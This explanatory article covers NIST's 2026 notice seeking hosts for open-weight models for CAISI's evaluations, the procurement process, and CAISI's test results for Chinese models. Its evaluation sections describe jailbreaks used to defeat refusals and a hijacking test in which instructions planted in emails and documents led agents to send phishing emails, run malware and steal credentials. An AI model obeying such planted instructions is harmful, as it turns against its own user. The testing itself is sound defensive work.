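# NIST's 2026 search for companies to host open-weight AI models for government evaluations

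## The agency, its task and open-weight models

On 24 February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked which companies could host and run open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests AI systems for national security risks, and NIST gave this testing as its reason in the notice, *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026). NIST posted a revised version on 10 March. Both times it was collecting information about possible suppliers, not offering to buy.

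### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST is a measurement agency inside the US Department of Commerce, not a regulator. It calibrates instruments, runs a time service, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and helps industry write technical standards. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes NIST's job in AI as developing voluntary standards, guidelines and frameworks for managing risk, in collaboration with the people they affect.

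CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. Under that name, its staff drafted guidelines for developers and, according to NIST, tested a model with the institute's British counterpart before the model's release. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The center stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described its new role as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

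Opinions differed on how much had changed besides the name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, while the nonprofit SSTI reported that the department had also adjusted the center's priorities. Both views have some merit. Tests of unreleased models, the work relevant to hosting, continued after June 2025, but the public purpose shifted toward serving industry. A week before the announcement, Lutnick told an awards ceremony that the government would check models for companies that wanted it, adding, "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

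The second renaming resulted from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows an edit dated 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST seems to have renamed the center within a month of the order, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed" on 28 October.

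The new terms cover the same things as the old ones. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of SI, which refers to the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Contracts and other documents from before the order keep their wording, as Wiley's alert explains, so the February notice still uses "CAISI" and "AI". In December Giella found agencies mixing old and new terms on a single web page. NIST's page for the renamed center also mixes them, with a link to a "CAISI Assessment" from the summer.

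The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

### What the government asks of CAISI

The task NIST cites in the notice comes from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy program of July 2025. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, the plan gives the center seventeen separate tasks. They cover security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition in AI, measurement science, voluntary standards and coordination among agencies.

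One of the seventeen leads directly to the search for a host. According to the notice, the plan has CAISI "evaluating frontier AI systems, including open weight AI models, for national security risks". Frontier systems are the most capable of their time. Hansen, who covered the notice for the trade publication MeriTalk, adds that CAISI is to do this work with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks.

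The center has additional duties for foreign models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads assessments of the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also looks for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. The recruitment page lists measuring foreign political bias among the center's projects. For national security, the center is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

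In practice, CAISI's work on foreign models overlaps heavily with its work on open-weight models. NIST's news list includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 among the models CAISI has examined in 2026. All three are open-weight models from Chinese companies.

Two limits on CAISI's mandate affect how it obtains models. First, the evaluations it leads are unclassified, although its agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies taking part. Second, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a program for the secure deployment of frontier models. Those agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials.

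The other limit is that developers take part by choice. They sign agreements with CAISI that let government evaluators test their strongest models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed. Their agreements build on partnerships that CAISI had announced earlier and that the parties renegotiated to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with reduced or no safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. This helps evaluators considerably, because they learn little about what a model can do in chemistry if it refuses to answer. A company that stopped providing such versions would not break any CAISI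 rule.

### A question sent to a downloaded model

None of those agreements is necessary for an open-weight model. To see why, suppose an analyst wants to ask such a model for the boiling point of acetone.

The analyst first downloads the model, which consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code. The weights hold what the model learned in training, when the developer ran an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusted the numbers until the model became good at predicting how a text continues. The analyst can run the model from the weights and code without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot take the files back.

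Most large models run on GPUs, processors that carry out many multiplications at once. For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights generally have to fit in the GPUs' memory. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. If each GPU has 140 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill five GPUs, and answering questions requires additional memory.

When a user asks for the boiling point of acetone, software splits the question into tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. For example, "acetone" might become "acet" and "one". The model uses these tokens and its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. After a few rounds, the text contains the answer, about 56 degrees Celsius. Running a trained model to produce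 output from an input is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

Hosting a model means keeping it loaded on servers so that users can send it requests at any time, whereas an analyst with a single question could load the model, ask the question and shut everything down. The host is whoever runs the servers. Users normally send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a question to the model and receive the answer. Commercial hosts usually charge for each token in both the question and the answer.

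Evaluations need a setup this large because they involve far more than a single question about acetone. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, has 600 questions, and FedScoop reports that Scale ran roughly 30 models through it. Even at one attempt per question, that is about 18,000 answers for one test in one field.

An open-weight model is one whose weights are available to download. An open-source model, in the strict sense borrowed from ordinary software, also comes with its training code and at least a good description of its training data, so that others can study how the developer made the model and build on it. Many developers release only the weights, and people often call their models open-source anyway. An evaluator can do most of its work with the weights alone, but without the training data it cannot be sure whether the test questions,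 or something close to them, were in the training text.

With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or approves. The analyst can still ask the model about acetone through an app or an API, but only while the developer allows it, and only in the version the developer chooses to serve.

A closed model can become open-weight. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights only later. The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in August that it too would produce open-weight models, for scientific research, starting with one called Genesis-Science-1.

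### Three ways to reach an open-weight model

Because the weights are public, the analyst can choose where the question about acetone goes.

| Route | Who runs the servers | Who else receives the question | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API | The developer | The developer | An account and payment |
| Another company's hosting | The hosting company | The hosting company | A contract and payment |
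| The user's own servers | The user | Nobody | GPUs, and engineers to run them |

The developer's API is the easiest option and would be fine for questions about acetone, but it suits CAISI badly. The questions would go straight to the company whose model is being examined, possibly for backdoors, and the developer could train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely available ones, meaning that they score well on familiar questions without being better at the subject. The API may also give different results from the published model, because the developer may filter requests on its servers or serve a different version. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, so a test of what a stranger could do with it should use the downloaded weights.

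CAISI would avoid both problems by running the model on its own servers, but it would then have to obtain the GPUs, find people to operate them, and repeat much of the setup for each new model. The hardware would also stand idle between evaluations unless somebody else could use it. If another company hosts the model, CAISI avoids this work, but an outsider handles the questions and has to be trusted to run the model correctly.

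CAISI has no such choice with closed models, so it did not need to advertise for help with them. Because only the developer has the weights, the developer serves the model under a voluntary agreement, often with the safeguards turned down. CAISI gets a working service but depends on the company's goodwill. It can start evaluating an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as early as the day the weights are released, but no one is obliged to run the model for it.

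NIST wrote that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services". Someone does have to host the models, but it does not have to be a company. The government's own servers would also meet the need, and the notice does not compare the two options.

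## What the notice asked for and what it committed NIST to

NIST's inquiry was a sources-sought notice, in which a US agency describes something it may want to buy and asks which companies could supply it. NIST did not offer to pay for responses, chose no supplier and remained free to drop the idea.

### A question to the market

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, treats this kind of inquiry as market research, which *Part 10* (2026) covers. An agency must do market research before it drafts the requirements for a new purchase, and before it invites offers above a certain value. It must find out whether capable suppliers exist, whether an ordinary commercial service would meet the need, and whether small businesses could compete. If nothing on the market fits, the agency must consider whether it can restate the need so that something does.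 Besides publishing a notice, officials may read catalogs, contact people in the industry or search databases of existing contracts.

If the agency then decides to buy, it issues a solicitation, a document inviting companies to make offers or quote prices on defined terms. For hosting, NIST expected to use a request for quotation (RFQ), the type used to request prices. The agency buys only at the award, when it signs a contract or places an order with one or more of the companies that replied.

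NIST wrote that the notice was not an RFQ or "any commitment by the Government to issue a solicitation or award a contract", and that no solicitation documents existed. Some bid-listing sites, which republish government notices for companies looking for work, mislabeled it anyway. NationGraph lists it as *AI Model Hosting and Inference (RFQ)* and offers the "Latest RFP PDF", although NIST had issued no request for proposal (RFP), which is another type of solicitation. SamSearch heads its copy of the notice "Closed Solicitation", though the entry below gives the correct type. A company that trusted these labels might wrongly conclude that it had missed a chance to bid.

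NIST would assume unlimited rights to any technical data that a company sent without marking it as proprietary or restricted. NIST had few obligations to the companies in return. FAR requires an agency to document the results of its market research in a way that suits the size of the purchase, but Part 10 does not require it to publish them, so the names of the companies that replied may never become public.

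### From seven requirements to ten

On 24 February, NIST listed seven requirements:

1. Newly released models up and running within "the first few business days".
2. Accurate inference, including reasoning and the use of software tools, with a checklist for testing it.
3. Capacity that grows quickly with demand, without CAISI having to reserve all of it in advance.
4. A large selection of models by default, and others on request.
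5. No retention of inference data, such as the questions and the model's answers.
6. High uptime, so that the service is rarely unavailable.
7. A price "in line with typical industry pricing".

Almost nothing on NIST's list is precise enough to judge whether a company meets it. NIST did not say how many models count as a large selection, what level of uptime counts as high or how many tokens CAISI expected to use, and it gave no budget. That is acceptable at this stage because the FAR only requires an agency to describe its needs in enough detail to research the market. NIST also made clear that the list was incomplete. No company could have worked out a total price from it, so an RFQ would have needed many more numbers.

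On 10 March, the day responses were due, NIST published a revised version with the changes underlined. It kept all seven requirements and expanded the third, asking explicitly for high throughput (the volume of tokens going in and out) and high concurrency (the number of requests at one time). It also added three requirements:

8. Raw prompting, which means sending text to a model without a chat template, the fixed formatting that turns a conversation into the text a model reads.
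9. Direct access to GPUs, on which CAISI could run any program that needs them and not only a hosted model.
10. Security controls from a NIST standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, with all equipment, storage and processing in the United States.

NIST gave no reasons for the changes, which probably reduced the number of companies that could qualify. The original seven requirements are close to what commercial hosts already sell, which is API access to a catalog of models, priced by use. Direct GPU access means the customer rents the machines, and a company may sell one service without the other. The security controls had to cover every component that stored, processed or transmitted the sensitive information. NIST also preferred hosts with certain outside security certifications but did not require them.

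The revision did not change the price requirement, but "typical industry pricing" is harder to define for the longer list, since a host may charge by the token for an API and by the hour for a GPU. NIST did not say whether one company had to provide everything or the agency might split the purchase.

### What companies had to send

Each company emailed NIST a capability statement, a Word document of at most 12 pages. The company had to identify itself, give its size, and describe its relevant capabilities and experience with similar work. It also had to list any existing government contracts through which an agency could buy from it.

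NIST did not ask for prices or a demonstration, so the responses could show which companies considered themselves capable, but not whether they served models correctly or what they would charge CAISI.

The question about existing contracts may have mattered more than it seems, because a host that already held a suitable contract would have had an advantage over an equally good one that did not. Many agencies buy through governmentwide contracts, under which the government has already settled general terms with a group of suppliers and an agency only has to place an order. Under the recently rewritten purchasing rules in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, an agency first checks whether a commercial service on an existing governmentwide contract would meet its needs. If none would, it considers changing its requirements to fit one before looking elsewhere. The National Law Review explains that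 agencies had 30 days to adopt the rewritten parts once the council had published them, ahead of formal rulemaking.

NIST also wanted to know whether small businesses could do the work. If enough of them could, it might limit the competition to them, as Hansen reported when the notice first appeared. In the industry category NIST chose, which covers computing infrastructure and web hosting, a company counts as small if its average annual receipts are no more than $40 million.

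That limit could be a problem for a service that depends on many expensive GPUs. A small company might get around it by reselling a larger host's capacity, but set-asides often restrict this. In a March 2025 notice about a different AI contract, NIST (2025) warned that the winner of a set-aside could pay no more than half of its government money to firms that did not qualify for the set-aside. A similar rule for hosting would have made simple reselling difficult. Under FAR, agencies are also supposed to ask whether small businesses are likely to make competitive offers at fair market prices, so the existence of a few small hosts would not have been enough by itself to justify a set-aside.

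### The timetable

NIST expected to issue an RFQ in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 and to make an award no later than the third. The government's fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, which gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | NIST publishes the notice |
| 10 March | Original deadline for responses; NIST publishes the revised notice |
| 16 March | Revised deadline for responses |
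| 31 March | Last day of the quarter in which NIST expected to issue an RFQ |
| 30 June | Last day of the quarter by whose end NIST expected to make an award |

Companies had 14 days to answer the first version but only six, including a weekend, to answer the second. NIST did not say whether companies that had already replied should reply again. Some readers may have missed the change. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), last updated on 18 March, two days after the revised deadline, still reported that NIST "is seeking" partners.

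The revision also cut NIST's own time by six days, because it extended the deadline for responses without moving the expected date of the RFQ. NIST now had 15 days to read the responses, decide whether to set the competition aside, choose a type of contract and write an RFQ with the missing figures. This was possible if most of the RFQ was already drafted, but it left little time to learn from the responses.

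### What NIST had bought in 2025

NIST had already used this process to find help with AI evaluations, but in 2025 it was looking for expertise rather than computing power. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Cyber Capabilities of AI Models*, a notice with a deadline of 31 January 2025, sought companies to build automated tests and simulated environments to measure how well models carry out cyberattacks.

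The March 2025 notice concerned software engineering and AI research. NIST wanted tests of whether models could write and repair software, run experiments on other models, or sabotage the work. The notice allowed 15-page responses, three pages more than in 2026, and asked for staff with three to five years of experience in AI. It also asked companies that had done similar work for prices, which NIST would use for budgeting. It used a different industry category, with a small-business limit of $19 million.

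A NIST plan to buy tests of chemical and biological capabilities shows what the later steps look like. On 22 April 2025, NIST published a presolicitation notice, which tells companies that a solicitation is coming. In that notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST said it expected to post the request for quotations (RFQ) about seven days later. It was still not bound to buy, because it lacked some of the approvals it needed within the government and reserved the right to cancel.

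NIST made the award on 14 August, 114 days after the presolicitation notice. The five winners were Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Signature Science identified CAISI as the customer in its announcement, which IC News reprinted as *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. The hosting schedule was somewhat faster, with 91 days between the last expected dates for an RFQ and an award.

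The five companies received basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders without ordering anything. The agreements had a ceiling of $3 million, the most that the government may order. Federal Compass's *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* (2025) shows $331,800 in commitments to SecureBio, about 11% of the ceiling. Any figure in a future hosting award could also be a ceiling rather than a commitment.

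NIST bought cyber tests less visibly. HigherGov (2025), a site that compiles federal contract records, shows that in September 2025 NIST placed an order with the company Analygence, worth up to $2,095,338 over a year, for tasks that test the cyber capabilities of frontier models. NIST used its existing contracts for cybersecurity and privacy support rather than a competition open to all, and received two bids.

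### After the deadlines

By early December 2026, months after both of NIST's expected dates, no RFQ, award or cancellation for the hosting service had appeared in news coverage or on bid-listing sites. The only federal notice in SamSearch's category for AI model hosting is NIST's.

This is weak evidence that NIST bought nothing, because NIST could have used an existing contract, as it did for the cyber tests, and sent the RFQ only to companies that held that contract. The order might then have appeared in USAspending, the government's spending database, without a public announcement and perhaps under a title that mentions neither CAISI nor hosting.

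NIST may also have postponed the purchase. Under the standard text of the FAR, officials placing an order under an existing contract can rely on market research up to 18 months old if it is still accurate and relevant. They could therefore use responses from March 2026 until September 2027. But hosting changes quickly, and a company's list of models or stock of GPUs could be out of date well before then.

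In August 2026, after the notice, NIST ordered four Nvidia HGX B300 servers, which are built for training and running large AI models, for about $2.2 million. According to HigherGov (2026), it bought them through a governmentwide contract that NASA runs, in a small-business competition that drew nine bids. Servers like these would let NIST host some open-weight models itself, but nothing in HigherGov's record connects them with CAISI or the notice, and other parts of NIST could use the same hardware.

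NIST reports that CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 after the model's release on 16 June, so CAISI had some way of running or reaching open-weight models that summer. It could have used a new hosting contract, but also an older arrangement, the developer's API or the government's own servers.

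## How CAISI tests open-weight models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six evaluations of open-weight models, all from Chinese developers. They cover what a model can do, whether it refuses harmful requests, whether attackers can hijack an agent built on it, and whether its answers reflect Chinese censorship.

### A test for each question

CAISI measures capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model being tested receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the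 flaw.

The benchmark uses 16 "flags" to mark what an exploit achieves. The lesser ones include crashing V8, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The score is the percentage of flags the model captures across all 41 tasks, so a model can score 30% without completing any attack.

To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage and ways around common defenses. Each has a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, because many questions about hacking could just as well come from someone defending a network. CAISI sends the requests first on their own and then with a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. For each model, it uses the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI counts the responses that fully comply and measures how much relevant detail they contain,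 since a model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

Hijacking targets agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as handling someone's email. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. CAISI's test, HijackEval, places the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI plants attacks in all three and checks whether the agent carries out any of four malicious tasks. For each combination, CAISI picks the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measures its success on another, so that a lucky result on the first set does not inflate the figure. An automated system also searches for new attacks tailored to each model.

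To test for censorship, CAISI asks the model questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and compares the answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The score is the average percentage of talking points that the model's answers agree with.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The first evaluation, which NIST announced on 30 September 2025, covered all four questions. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

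Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the US models did.

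On 12 December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40.0% on Cybench, one of two cyber benchmarks. CAISI's description fits less well on the other, CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On one set of math problems, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 91.8%.

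Kimi's censorship score depended heavily on the language. The model agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Its later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship scores.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the scoring model

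In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. These are some of the results, in percent except for the last row:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
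| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | High school contest math | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Combined score | All five fields | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students by their answers to exam questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability *p* that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

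*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below.

CAISI can't observe a model's ability (θ) or a task's difficulty (δ) directly, so it finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used this method to estimate its score on the full set from those results.

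The scores are easiest to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In this model, an AI model with ability θ has odds of *e*^(θ − δ) on a task of difficulty δ. When two AI models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales its scores so that an AI model scoring 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of success on the same task (NIST, 2026).

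GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task should be 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or about a 93% chance of success. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio is between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent.

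The difference looks smaller over a whole benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two models scored 79% and 46%, the stronger model's odds of solving a task are only about four times the other's. This is partly because a benchmark includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither solves.

A single score per model also hides differences between fields. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on all three math benchmarks, even though Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher overall, which implies about three times the odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro's combined score is low because of its results in hacking, software and abstract reasoning, so the separate results are more useful to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

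CAISI estimates how many months a model trails the leading US models by comparing its scores with those of older US models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

### Three evaluations in the summer of 2026

GLM-5.2, which NIST reported on in July, was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was still well behind the strongest US models on ExploitBench, scoring 21.4% against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected users.

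Other estimates of the cyber gap are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

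GLM-5.2 did better on security than CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek might suggest. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also withstood more rounds of tailored attacks than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, though fewer than the closed US models. It refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models.

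Less than a week after the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They ran only a limited set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

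The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These were the results:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A real network might be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

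Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

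CAISI's ExploitBench result for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. The figure appears in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on tests by Japan's own AI Safety Institute. Z.ai published scores too, in its model description, *GLM-5.3*. Together the sources give several results for the same two models:

| Who ran or published the test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
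|---|---|---|
| CAISI, report on GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | – |
| CAISI and the UK institute, report on Kimi K3 | 24% | – |
| CAISI, assessment of GLM-5.3 | – | about 61% |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% |

CAISI has not explained in either July report why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other. The first figure has a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. Different test settings could easily have caused the gap. The Japanese institute first measured 17.5% for GLM-5.2 and got 21.0% after changing three settings in its test software. Kimi K3's 32% is clearly higher than both July figures.

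The results for GLM-5.3 are not fully comparable either. CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and counted the best, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. Even so, the score more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in both the Japanese institute's results and Z.ai's.

### Disputes over benchmarks, framing and cost

V4 Pro looked better on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks than on CAISI's. In DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI responded that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them by their results. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used non-public tasks, which V4 Pro was less likely to have trained on.

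This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad, but it does not show whether the set of tests is balanced. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and V4 Pro would have come closer to the frontier if mathematics had counted for more. CAISI also published a chart contrasting DeepSeek's benchmarks with its own, but included only those of its own on which V4 Pro trailed. CAISI's full table of results, on the same page, is fairer.

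The disagreement about the lag is smaller than it appears in CAISI's report. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes this estimate in the Council's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) and considers it broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months.

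In the same article, written before CAISI's report, Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the performance gap "the wrong question". He thinks adoption matters more, because countries and companies may choose a good-enough model that is cheap and open over a better one that isn't. He was criticizing the news coverage, but his point also applies to an evaluation whose main finding is a lag in months. CAISI had looked at adoption in its first two evaluations. It found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and that Kimi K2 Thinking had few users by comparison. Its report on V4 Pro has no such figures.

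The government presented the first DeepSeek evaluation in openly partisan terms. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The headline results compared DeepSeek with the best US models, which were mostly closed. DeepSeek looked much better against gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In the table CAISI published in December, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on all six benchmarks outside cybersecurity and lost on both cyber benchmarks. This may be the more useful comparison for a company choosing between models it can download.

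The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, which gives it a reason to concentrate on them. Its later reports are also more even in tone. CAISI described GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security as "mixed", and it ran the math benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

CAISI's conclusion about cost changed between its two DeepSeek evaluations. In September 2025, it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Horowitz wrote that V4 was "at least four times cheaper than American competitors", a much larger advantage than CAISI found.

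The difference probably comes largely from the choice of competitor. CAISI left out US models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini remained. It then compared the total cost of tasks that both models solved. This is a sensible way to find the cheapest model at a given level of performance, because a model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it uses far more tokens. But it excludes the expensive US models that V4 Pro might replace for customers who would accept a weaker model.

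CAISI's calculation also relied on the developers' own prices. McGuire argued that Chinese subsidies probably helped keep DeepSeek's prices low, and that the prices meant little while the company lacked the chips to serve most customers. Other hosts may charge more or less than DeepSeek.

Japan's AI Safety Institute pointed out, according to 日本時事新聞, that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the protections that surround it in a real browser. A successful exploit in the test would not necessarily break into someone's computer. A high score also does not show that a model can find new flaws, because the flaws in the test are public and the model may have seen analyses of them, or even working exploits, in its training data.

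### Why refusal tests understate misuse

CAISI's refusal tests measure only what someone can get out of a model through prompts. People who run an open-weight model on their own servers can also remove its safeguards, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on misuse. Complying with many harmful requests is evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model that refuses them all may still be dangerous once someone removes its safeguards.

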